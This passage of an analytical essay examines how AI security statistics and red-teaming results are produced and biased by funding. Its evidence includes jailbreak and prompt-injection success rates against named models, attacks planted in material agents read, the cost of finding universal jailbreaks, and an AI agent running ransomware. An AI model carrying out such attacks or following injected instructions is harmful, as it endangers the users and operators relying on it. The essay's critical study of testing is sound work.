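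In *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys*, Florêncio and Herley concluded that nobody should put any faith in the cybercrime surveys of their time. Their colleague Adam Shostack thought survey questions about what people know, such as their budget, or what they think can be useful if the person asked has the answer. A security chief knows what the company spent on repairs after an attack, but seldom whether the attacker used AI.

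A 2025 survey of 1,100 security leaders, sponsored by CrowdStrike, belongs in the second group. Gooding reports that 38 percent of the chief information security officers surveyed ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. Outliers can't distort this result because each person gives one answer, and if all 1,100 were security chiefs chosen at random, the margin of error would be about 3 points. So it may be a decent measure of worry. The magazine CSO Online reported it under a headline calling AI-enabled ransomware the top concern of security chiefs "with good reason", but the survey contained no evidence of such attacks. The article acknowledged that it didn't give a full picture of how ransomware gangs use AI. Security chiefs also read the trade press, so a figure like MIT's can increase the worry recorded in the next survey.

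Beaumont answered that he had never seen an AI ransomware incident, and dozens of security professionals agreed with him. Their replies are useful because they handle incidents, but people who reply to a sceptical post are not a random sample. The replies are also out of date. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described an attack in which an AI agent ran the ransomware, according to ZeroFox, another security company. The agent printed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the attackers almost certainly couldn't have unlocked the files for a victim who paid. The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that Bitcoin's own documentation uses as an example. Sysdig thought that a model might have copied it from its training data, or that the attackers might have chosen it. This case shows that such attacks exist, but not how common they are.

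### What only the AI companies can see

The companies that run the models can read what attackers ask for. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on people who misuse their systems, but many security professionals dismiss these reports as advertising. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* argues that this is a mistake, because nobody outside these companies could have found the early attempts at autonomous attacks that the reports describe. The reports also include the fairly mundane finding that attackers mostly use AI to speed up old methods such as phishing. Security professionals have complained for years that vendors hide their own breaches, so Forrester thinks it odd to punish the ones that disclose misuse.

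Forrester writes of these reports, "It is marketing, and we can't forget that," because each one shows customers that the company noticed an attack and stopped it. Forrester also advises security chiefs to use the reports as "ammo" when they ask for bigger budgets, so both the companies and the security chiefs have some reason to prefer an alarming version.

Forrester is right that outsiders should read these reports because only the vendor can see the attacks, but that also means nobody else can check its account of them. Forrester's argument is stronger for descriptions of methods, which defenders can test against their own systems, than for percentages.

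It is at least clear what some of the percentages count. In 2026 Anthropic studied 832 accounts of attackers who had used its models. It found that 560 of them (67.3 percent) had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, while 54 (6.5 percent) had used it to move around inside a network they had already broken into. Because Anthropic gives the number of accounts, readers can see that the 67.3 percent is a share of attackers already using AI, not of all attackers. The headline "two-thirds of hackers use AI to prepare attacks" would therefore be wrong, for much the same reason as MIT's. The 6.5 percent also fits badly with the working paper's claim that AI was already automating entire attacks, although attackers may have used other companies' models for the later stages.

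Anthropic's risk scores for these accounts are harder to assess. They combine the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the harm and the actual or potential impact. Claude itself grades the attacker's technical skill from the prompts and the tools used. That may be the only practical way to read so many conversations, but as with any automatic judge in an attack test, it raises the question of how often people who read the same conversations would agree with the grades.

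### What would make a threat statistic checkable

The most useful disclosure about an incident count is the rule for labelling an incident as an AI attack, along with the evidence for each label. Sysdig's account includes some of this evidence, since anyone can look up the Bitcoin address. Readers also need to know which incidents make up the total, which period they cover and who collected them. The tables in the MIT paper gave enough of this information to expose the paper's problems, and many vendors' press releases give less.

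Florêncio and Herley would ignore any survey that doesn't disclose its method, and any loss estimate published without the median or another measure of how concentrated the losses are. A survey on AI incidents should also report the exact question, how many companies were invited and how many replied, and how many victims the estimate is based on. In the example above, a reader who saw a median loss of $10,000 beside an average of $134,750 among the 40 victims would know to ask about the largest answer.

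AI companies can't publish their users' conversations, and security companies must also protect their customers' information. But both could let an outside researcher examine a random sample in confidence. The sample needn't be large. If the researcher looked at 50 of the 2,272 ransomware attacks and found signs of AI in none of them, the share with such signs would probably be below about 7 percent. An attacker could use AI without leaving signs of it, but a vendor that claims 80 percent of the attacks used AI ought to be able to show signs of it in most of the 50.

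## Who pays for the evidence, and what payment does to it

Few vendors publish tables like those that revealed the flaws in the ransomware paper, so a reader has to consider how a vendor's income might have shaped its evidence, even if nobody lied.

Payment can bias which questions people study, which test settings they use and which results they publish, even when every published number is correct. It can also make the numbers themselves wrong. Repeating a test will expose a wrong number, but it won't reveal that someone ran four other tests and didn't publish the results.

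Suppose a vendor honestly runs five tests of a guardrail that catches 85 percent of attacks. Each test uses a different set of messages, and the results are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the vendor publishes only the best result, the published figure will be about 90 percent on average, because the best of five results is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Anyone who repeats the published test on the same messages will get the same result.

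### How payment reaches the result

Companies that measure AI security risks often also sell protection against them. SPLX, which sold both attack tests and guardrails, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 around its release in August 2025. On SPLX's overall score, where higher is safer, GPT-5 got 11 with no written instructions and 55 with instructions hardened against attack. The older GPT-4o got 29 and 97. SPLX concluded that a protection layer "like SPLX's Guardrails" was indispensable, because only monitoring during use can catch what tests miss. That may be so, but its comparison didn't include a model with a guardrail. GPT-4o reached 97 with better instructions alone, so the scores support rewriting the instructions at least as well as they support buying a guardrail.

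Companies also decide which results to publish. VentureBeat compared what four developers published about prompt injection in 2026. Anthropic reported success rates for four kinds of use, at up to 200 attempts each. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of use, and Google had no prompt injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. Someone collecting alarming percentages would find most of them in Anthropic's documents, so publishing more results can make a company look less safe.

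A tester that hopes for another contract has reason to go along with the client on judgement calls, such as how many tries to allow or whether a borderline answer counts as a success. A tester may also hope that a company it tests will acquire it. Some firms hold several roles, as AIUC does by offering both a certificate for AI agents and insurance tied to it.

### A tester joins the company it tested

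On 11 December 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2, Promptfoo tested the model with its free attack software. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025) reports that undisguised harmful requests succeeded in 9 of 210 cases, single-message jailbreaks in 122 of 200 (61.0 percent), and jailbreaks spread over a conversation in 161 of 205 (78.5 percent). Promptfoo ran these tests with the model's reasoning turned off. That afternoon it repeated the test with a low level of reasoning and published the lower jailbreak success rates, 55.1 and 61.8 percent. It also published the settings file, so that anyone with access to the model could rerun the test.

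Three months later OpenAI agreed to buy the firm, and plans to build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for business agents. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down its own evaluation product and recommended Promptfoo instead. Promptfoo's project page now describes the software as part of OpenAI and lists OpenAI and Anthropic as users, so OpenAI owns a tool that its rival Anthropic uses for testing.

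In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo wrote that the tool would remain open source and keep supporting many companies' models. OpenAI said it would continue building the open-source project. Neither statement mentions the independence of results, or whether the team will still publish critical reports on OpenAI's models.

The software promise does protect against bias in what people find. The tests run on the user's own machine, and the licence lets anyone copy the code and continue from an older version, so OpenAI could not easily weaken a test without somebody noticing. Reports like the one from December are more exposed to bias, because outsiders can't tell when one is missing. The sale may also do some good, since the founders expect to work directly with the people who build the models. The December report is some evidence that hope of a sale had not made Promptfoo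 lenient, although the companies haven't said when their talks began.

### Gray Swan's benchmark in Anthropic's system card

In a system card, a developer describes the tests it ran on a new model. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, supplies some of those tests. It also sells Cygnal, a guardrail, and Shade, a program that attacks models automatically. In a funding announcement, Gray Swan (2026) wrote that 11 recent system cards cite it, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and that it had over 20 customers. One of its investors said that few security vendors "count frontier labs as customers". The announcement presents closeness to the developers as a reason to trust the company. It doesn't discuss independence, and a sceptic would see that closeness as a conflict of interest.

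AI developers also help fund Gray Swan's public contests, in which people compete to trick models. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for one contest in autumn 2026. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, in which participants sign nondisclosure agreements.

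People connect the companies too. Zico Kolter, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Gray Swan, sits on OpenAI's board. Fortune (2025) described Kolter as the leader of a four-person panel that can halt OpenAI's releases if it finds them unsafe. OpenAI disclosed Kolter's Gray Swan role, then an advisory one, when it announced the appointment in 2024. When Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, the foundation said that Christiano, as a senior technical advisor, would recuse himself. OpenAI does not seem to have published a similar statement about Kolter and Gray Swan. Few people know as much about breaking models as Kolter, which is a good reason to have such an expert on the panel and also the reason for the overlap.

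Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports results from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the developers and with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks from its contests, choosing those that had worked on many models, and used them in 37 scenarios. Attackers given 15 tries succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0 percent of cases. The rate was 9.2 percent for the best model from another company and between 24 and 53 percent for most of the others. Anthropic calls the benchmark "external" and names Gray Swan's partners, but the section on it gives no financial terms.

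Anthropic leaves out models that contestants had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than one the contestants never saw. This is fair for comparing models, but a real attacker would tailor attacks to Fable 5.1 too. Anthropic also publishes a test that comes closer to this situation. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade on 40 coding scenarios and then let it try each one 200 times. It succeeded in 56.87 percent of its attempts against Fable 5.1 without Anthropic's extra protection, and broke 38 of the 40 scenarios at least once. Anthropic considers this attacker's advantage unrealistic because it practised on the test scenarios. All its successes came when a safety filter had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as happens in the real product.

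The card's opening summary gives one result on prompt injection, that Fable 5.1 is Anthropic's most robust model yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. The 56.87 percent appears some 80 pages later. The summary of the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 likewise highlighted the best score yet on that benchmark. Researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula objected that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection. In its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Simula acknowledges that the card reports this, but says it does so quietly, under a reassuring headline. The analysis also finds comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

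None of this suggests that Gray Swan skews its numbers in Anthropic's favor. Gray Swan found that its earlier test runs labelled as having reasoning off had left it on, and Anthropic published the correction. Anthropic will use the harsher attacker as its main coding benchmark from now on. The visible bias is in which results Anthropic includes in its summary.

### Schulhoff's case against the trade

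Schulhoff objects to the conflicts of interest, and also argues that the product that finds the failures and the product sold to fix them are both nearly worthless to an ordinary company. If automated attacks work on every current model, a vendor's alarming report shows only that the customer uses a language model. The guardrail fails too, on this view, because vendors test it on prompts that people wrote to attack something else.

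One part of Schulhoff's argument doesn't hold up. He says a model like GPT-5 has a 1 followed by a million zeros possible prompts, so even a filter that stops 99 percent of attacks leaves more than anyone could ever check. The same would be true of a filter that let through one attack in a billion. A more useful measure is how long an attacker needs to find a prompt that works. If each new attempt has an independent 1 percent chance, an attacker has a 63 percent chance of success within 100 attempts. That is poor protection if a shop doesn't notice the failed attempts, but decent protection if it blocks an account after five.

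The better evidence is the study of adaptive attacks by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, which Schulhoff co-wrote. A further test used Gray Swan's stronger attacker and a protection layer that the developer built itself. Anthropic's "probes" are a kind of guardrail because they inspect what an agent reads before the model acts on it. The table gives Anthropic's figures for models with reasoning on.

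| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

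In the scenario columns, the attacker breaks nearly everything within 200 tries, with or without the probes, much as Schulhoff would predict. The attempt columns look different. If all scenarios were equally hard, an attacker would need about two tries on average against Fable 5.1 without probes and about eight with them. The success rates per attempt also differ a great deal between models, so a buyer can learn something from an automated attack if the report counts attempts as well as successes.

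Vendors make a similar reply in their own writing. Promptfoo called reasoning a real improvement against jailbreaks, though not a complete fix, and advised companies to combine several defences. Gray Swan argues that its contests keep supplying new attacks, which it uses to retrain its guardrail. Schulhoff answers that guardrails did not deter the people who attacked them in live challenges. But those people had entered a contest, where a failed attempt has few consequences and nobody is reported to the police.

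Schulhoff also has a stake in this. Schulhoff sells courses and private testing, and runs HackAPrompt, a platform that competes with Gray Swan's contests and claims more than 50,000 members, compared with Gray Swan's 15,000. Schulhoff's post dismisses automated testing and recommends hiring an expert, which suits a business that sells human testers and training. But other parts of the post go against that interest. It tells most companies that they needn't worry about prompt injection, and most researchers to stop inventing attacks. It also approves of some of what AI security vendors sell: monitoring, compliance and governance tools, and very narrow filters. In February 2026 Schulhoff added a note admitting that the post had misdescribed CaMeL, a defence that decides what an assistant may do before the assistant reads anything untrustworthy, and that the attack described in the post would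 not work against it.

People who don't sell guardrails have reached part of the same conclusion. Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* summarises a report from DEF CON, a large hacker conference, where nearly 500 people tested AI models and even newcomers found weaknesses. The report's writers concluded that red teaming alone cannot protect AI systems.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

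No one has run an experiment on who pays AI security testers, but economists have run one on pollution auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 of these factories over two years. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians remeasured some of the same chimneys and drains, and in the second year these auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

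Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the technicians found that 59 percent did. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully when the factory wasn't paying them. Factories in the new system then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the plants that had polluted the most. The researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed.

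This is a nearly pure case of bias in what people find, and it applies best to AI testing when the payer wants a clean result, as with a developer commissioning tests for a system card or a company that needs a report to show its customers. A vendor that tests a shop's chatbot in the hope of selling the shop a guardrail has the opposite incentive, to find as many problems as possible. AI test results are also harder to check than chimney readings. A technician can measure the same chimney with a second instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. There is no legal limit for attack success, and two honest testers' results can differ by tens of points. This makes a false result harder to prove and gives testers more room to please a client without falsifying anything.

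### Drug trials

The best evidence on how payment affects what gets studied and published comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research, combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It found company-funded studies 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 19 to 37 percent. If half of the other studies reported that a product worked, about 64 percent of company-funded ones would. Company-funded studies were also 34 percent more likely to draw a favourable conclusion.

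The company-funded studies did not have more of the usual faults, such as poor randomisation, and they were better at hiding from patients and doctors which treatment each patient had received. So the difference probably comes from something else, such as comparing the drug with a weak alternative, choosing an unsuitable dose, or publishing selectively. Some of the difference may be innocent, because companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work.

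Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) reviewed company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other, and found that the overall result favoured the funder's drug in 90 percent of them. The paper's title begins *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. When guardrail vendors each come first in their own comparisons, they probably get that result by similar means.

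Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) could measure selective publication directly, because the US drug regulator holds trial results whether or not a journal publishes them. Of 74 antidepressant trials, the regulator judged 38 positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, journals published three as negative and 11 in a way that made them look positive, and 22 were never published. As a result, 94 percent of the published trials appeared positive, while the regulator had judged only 51 percent of all the trials positive.

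Nobody could repeat that study for AI security, since no regulator holds the unpublished tests. The DEF CON report recommended a shared catalogue of AI flaws, like the one that software engineers have kept since 1999. This would help people fix flaws, but it wouldn't record the tests that found none. A drug trial takes years and many people know about it, while Cisco's test of DeepSeek cost less than $50, so a vendor could run dozens of tests and publish one. But a rival can also afford to repeat a $50 test. The 27 percent figure shouldn't be applied to AI security, because it describes medical studies, which have to follow rules on design and reporting.

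### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors paid for the grades until the agencies moved to issuer-pays, under which the borrower pays. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' grades for the same bonds before and after the second switch. While only Moody's charged borrowers, Standard & Poor's gave lower grades than Moody's did. After Standard & Poor's switched, its grades rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, because the expected fees were higher or the borrower was weaker.

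The consequences were worst for collateralised debt obligations, bundles of loans and bonds that banks cut into slices and sold before the financial crisis of 2008. Griffin and Tang examined 916 of them in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012). One leading agency had often adjusted its own model's result upwards, so that more of the bundle could carry the top grade, AAA. Before April 2007, 91 percent of the AAA slices met only the agency's standard for the grade below. Deals with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

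Borrowers could also shop around. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) showed in a theoretical model that grades can be too high even when every agency is honest, if the borrower sees several grades and publishes the best. The same reasoning applies to the vendor with five tests.

Most AI security indices do not fit this comparison. F5 and Cisco rank models mostly without a request from the developers, and they earn their money from companies that use the models. That is closer to Standard & Poor's before 1974, although F5 and Cisco also sell protection, which no rating agency did. The Gray Swan results in system cards are closer to issuer-pays, since developers are among its customers and choose which results to publish. Regulators often required banks and pension funds to follow bond ratings, whereas system cards have no such force. But economists could compare bond ratings with later defaults, while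 AI security results are harder to check because a hijacked agent may leave no trace.

### The case for vendor evidence

If buyers refused all paid evidence, they would have very little left. Vendors have much of the expertise, and the supply may be shrinking. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking an agent takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The most successful attacker in the company's original contest was a lawyer from Melbourne. Public bodies draw on the same people. The British and American institutes helped design a Gray Swan contest, and Dziemian (2026) reports for the company that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models in it. Every model failed at least once, including those from developers that had helped design the contest.

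Vendors also have data that academics would struggle to collect. Gray Swan reports more than a million recorded attacks from its contests. Vendors can test new models quickly, too. Promptfoo began testing GPT-5.2 within half an hour of its release and had its first serious finding five minutes later, whereas a journal article would have reached buyers after the next model had replaced GPT-5.2.

Reputation is a weaker safeguard than vendors suggest, because buyers seldom find out that a test was poor. It works better when customers can check the tests, which the furniture shop has no engineers to do. Anthropic's engineers can rerun Gray Swan's attacks, so Gray Swan had good reason to admit its mistake about reasoning settings.

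Rivals are a better check, at least when their interests differ. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, said its internal testing found that GPT-5 had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model. SPLX's co-founder Ante Gojsalic told CyberScoop that GPT-5 was "terrible" and no better than some open-source models. Because Microsoft gains from a safe model and SPLX from a dangerous one, neither statement is enough to establish how safe GPT-5 is. But the disagreement gave buyers a reason to test GPT-5 with their own instructions, which Microsoft's statement alone would not have done.

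Competition does less good when the rivals depend on the same payers. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, won business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, which predicted defaults less well. Testing firms competing to appear in the same few system cards would be similarly tempted to give favorable assessments. SPLX could contradict Microsoft because its income came from other companies, which were worried about the models they had bought.

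## Tests by organisations that do not sell the protection

Testers that do not sell guardrails have one less reason to exaggerate. They still have to pay their staff, get access to the products and publish results that the tested companies may dislike. Commercial laboratories, non-profits and government institutes each do this differently, and each approach affects the results.

### Two laboratories with plans for testing guardrails

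NSS Labs, based in Austin, Texas, tested security products from 2007 until its private equity owner closed it in 2020. According to NSS Labs (2025), founder Vikram Phatak relaunched the firm in July 2025 as a company owned by its senior staff. In April 2026 NSS Labs (2026) released a method for testing guardrails and similar products, which it calls AI Protection Systems. The method covers eight areas, including prompt injection, data theft, the tools that agents use and performance under load. NSS Labs plans to run hundreds of thousands of attack variations without showing vendors all the test cases beforehand, so vendors cannot simply tune their filters to the test.

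NSS Labs will test each product only on the features its maker documents, and doesn't intend to declare a winner. A vendor that documents few features would face fewer tests, so a buyer comparing two reports would first have to check what each one covered.

Keysight, which makes network testing equipment, is the lead partner and helps develop and run the tests. Its interests seem fairly harmless here. Knowles (2026) reports in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* that F5, AWS and Microsoft supported a white paper from NSS Labs on how buyers should judge guardrails. All three sell guardrails. They know a good deal about how such products fail, but they also have a reason to prefer criteria that their own products meet.

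In late July 2026 the research list on NSS Labs' website included the AI methodology but no AI test results, and none seem to have appeared since. The firm also sells private tests to vendors, and its *Testing for Security Vendors* offers to help them "support marketing claims with credible data". Before 2020 NSS Labs had a rule never to publish the results of paid engagements. Its June 2026 release, *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection*, covers a single vendor's network security product and doesn't mention who paid, so a reader can't tell whether the rule still applies.

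The Zscaler release gives the counts behind its percentages, and one pair doesn't match. It lists 311 of 317 attacks on software flaws as blocked, or 99.05 percent, but 311 of 317 is 98.1 percent. The right count is probably 314, because the release's separate figure for low-severity flaws fits three misses and can't fit six. The headline score of 98.85 percent appears to be a plain average of the 99.05 percent and the 98.65 percent for malware, which gives 317 attacks the same weight as 4,873 malware samples.

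SecureIQLab, also in Austin, has published a much fuller plan, the *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026). It has 32 scenarios and lists 18 products under consideration, including some from Check Point, F5, Palo Alto Networks, Google and HiddenLayer but none from AWS or Microsoft. Eight of the scenarios use harmless messages that resemble attacks, such as security training material, long contracts and order numbers that look like passwords, the last of which would matter to the furniture shop.

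A product scores 100 percent for blocking and logging an attack, 75 for blocking it without a log, 25 for only logging it and 0 for missing it. Suppose one guardrail blocks 70 of 100 attacks without logging them, another blocks and logs 60, and both miss the rest. They would score 52.5 and 60 percent. That ranking may suit a bank whose security staff read the logs, but a shop with nobody to read them would be better off with the guardrail that blocks 70.

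SecureIQLab tests each product with its vendor's recommended default settings, as most customers use them. As in GuardionAI's ranking, a product with a sensitive default will therefore catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

### How the laboratories earn their money

SecureIQLab (2026) pays for the AI test and accepts no money from vendors to run it, but its plan lets vendors buy the right to use their results in marketing afterwards. It also awards badges for vendors' advertisements. *Bridging the Security Intelligence Gap*, a SecureIQLab paper, gives the four ranks as Leader, Contender, Visionary and Upcomer, none of them very unflattering. A laboratory that sells marketing rights earns more when many products have results worth advertising, which is a milder version of the issuer-pays problem.

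SecureIQLab (2026) tested 12 cloud firewalls and reported security scores from 36.3 to 98.5 percent, so the sale of marketing rights hasn't prevented low scores. Palo Alto Networks (2026) advertised its result two weeks later.

A separate SecureIQLab test of 12 web-application firewalls included some prompt injection. Nine stopped every attack, and the weakest scored 35 percent. Filters have done poorly against adaptive attackers, so the nine perfect scores probably mean the attacks were easy. The test also included only 35 harmless messages of the kind people send to a language model. A product that blocked none of them could still wrongly block about 8 percent of such messages in practice.

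The rules for disputes may also push scores up. Vendors see their preliminary results and have two weeks to object, and the laboratory retests a product if it finds a mistake in its own setup. This is fair to vendors, since testers do make such mistakes, but a vendor has no reason to report a mistake that raised its score. If errors in both directions are equally common and vendors report only those that lowered their scores, the corrected scores will be too high on average.

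Vendors have little power to suppress a result under the plan. SecureIQLab will consider withdrawal only if the product is out of scope, the product is not yet on general sale, or the laboratory decides that publication would not serve the public interest. Bad scores are not a listed reason. A vendor that withdraws after testing appears in the report as "Tested, not published", so buyers can see that a result was withheld. The public-interest exception is the loosest, because the laboratory alone decides what it means.

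Other laboratories do not name the products that fail. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) names the 11 business security products that passed its test but not the three that failed, so a buyer who can't find a product on the list doesn't know whether it failed or never entered.

SecureIQLab planned to publish its AI results on 20 July 2026, before the Black Hat security conference in August, and AMTSO, a standards body for security testing, lists the same date. No report seems to have appeared by early December. Neither laboratory's plan therefore helps buyers much yet in choosing a guardrail, although they could use SecureIQLab's false-positive scenarios in their own trials.

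### The price of breaking a model

FAR.AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has published test results for models rather than security products. Its July 2026 leaderboard estimates how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area such as chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, finding universal jailbreaks cost under $300 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and an attack on Grok in the cyber area alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000. That is at least 240 times the cost for Grok across all subjects and more than 46 times the cost for Gemini.

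An attack success rate (ASR) shows how well the chosen attacks work, while the dollar figure measures the search for one that works. If trying one attack costs *c*, and a share *q* of the attacks turn out to be universal jailbreaks, then

expected cost of finding one = *c* / *q*

At $4 a try, finding an attack that works costs $60 on average if one attack in 15 works, and $4,000 if one in 1,000 does. If no attack works, the tester can only set a lower limit on the cost. After *n* failures in a row, the chance *q* that an attack works is probably below 3/*n*, so at a cost of *c* per try the expected cost is probably above *c* × *n*/3. The $14,000 is also a lower limit, and the true cost could be far higher.

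The two units can give very different impressions of the same model. An attacker pays for a universal jailbreak once and can then reuse it, so $58 spread over 1,000 harmful answers is about 6 cents each. An attack success rate of 100 percent doesn't measure whether the attacker needed a minute or a month.

Prices also have weaknesses, one of which is that they depend on the attacker's skill. FAR.AI's experienced tester found working combinations about 13 to 23 times as often as the random search did. If each combination cost the same to try, the tester would have cut the cost of the search by those factors, though the tester's pay could easily exceed the saving. A price would also fall if a developer charged less per message, even if the model resisted attacks just as well. Once someone posts a jailbreak online, the next attacker can use it for almost nothing.

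FAR.AI acknowledges that its figures are not market prices and that a model that withstood its attacks is not certified secure. It also withheld some attacks, which stops developers from training against them but leaves outsiders less to check. The subjects it tested matter more to governments than to the furniture shop, which worries about a planted review that triggers refunds. Still, FAR.AI tested the models with their developers' safeguards in place, whereas Cisco's May 2026 report covered models on their own.

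The leaderboard announcement names no funders. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has made public grants to FAR.AI. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic, whose model was one of the two that withstood the attacks. OpenAI, which made the other, let FAR.AI attack GPT-5 before its release. These ties are too loose to explain a gap between $58 and $14,000, but a leaderboard presented as independent should list them. Alarming results also help FAR.AI promote its "Minimal Standard for Safeguards", which it published on the same day as the announcement and suggests governments could require when they buy AI.

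Mozilla.ai, which belongs to the non-profit Mozilla Foundation, has tested guardrails that anyone can download. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* found some of them promising against prompt injection but weak at detecting when an agent misused its tools. PIGuard ranked first, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla*. The same detector caught 2.1 percent of attacks in one of Liu's tests. A tester with no product to sell can still choose messages that aren't representative.

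### Three tests of DeepSeek

A vendor, a government and a non-profit have all attacked DeepSeek's models, which allows a comparison between kinds of tester. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published on 30 September 2025 by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. With a common jailbreak technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, and the American models with 8 percent. CAISI also planted malicious instructions in material that agents read. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the American frontier models.

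FAR.AI tested the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused every harmful request made directly, but that three simple attacks succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every subject. One was a jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged after about 15 minutes' effort.

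| Tester | DeepSeek model | ASR with jailbreaks | Models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, January 2025 | R1 | 100% | o1-preview 26%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36%, Llama 3.1 405B 96% |
| CAISI, September 2025 | R1-0528 | 94% | American models 8% |
| FAR.AI, May 2026 | V4-Pro | 98% to 100% | None |

All three testers found that known kinds of attack got past DeepSeek's refusals nearly every time. Their agreement is good evidence because they used different requests, judges and attacks, and they earn money in somewhat different ways. It also suggests that Cisco got the main result right, despite using only 50 requests and having a product to sell. All three rates are too close to 100% to show whether DeepSeek improved over those 16 months.

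The three tests are weaker evidence for explanations of their results. Cisco suggested that cheap training had damaged R1's safety, and a commenter suggested that DeepSeek had made little effort. V4-Pro refused every direct request, which shows that its developer made some effort, at least on the easy cases. A buyer who had tested V4-Pro only with direct requests would have thought its safety excellent.

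CAISI and Cisco also disagree about how far DeepSeek trails its American rivals. CAISI found a gap of 86 points, but Cisco found almost none between R1 and Meta's Llama. CAISI compared DeepSeek with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose newer models also did best on FAR.AI's leaderboard. A comparison with models from xAI or Google might have shown a smaller gap. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented CAISI's evaluation as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI sells nothing, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which has a stake in American companies' success, so its choice of comparison models deserves the same scrutiny as a vendor's.

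The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government funds, has also moved towards measuring effort. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described universal jailbreaks for every system the institute had tested, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. Measured by ASR, both models would have counted as broken. Against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an attacker in 2026 needed 15 minutes.

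### Who can stop a test

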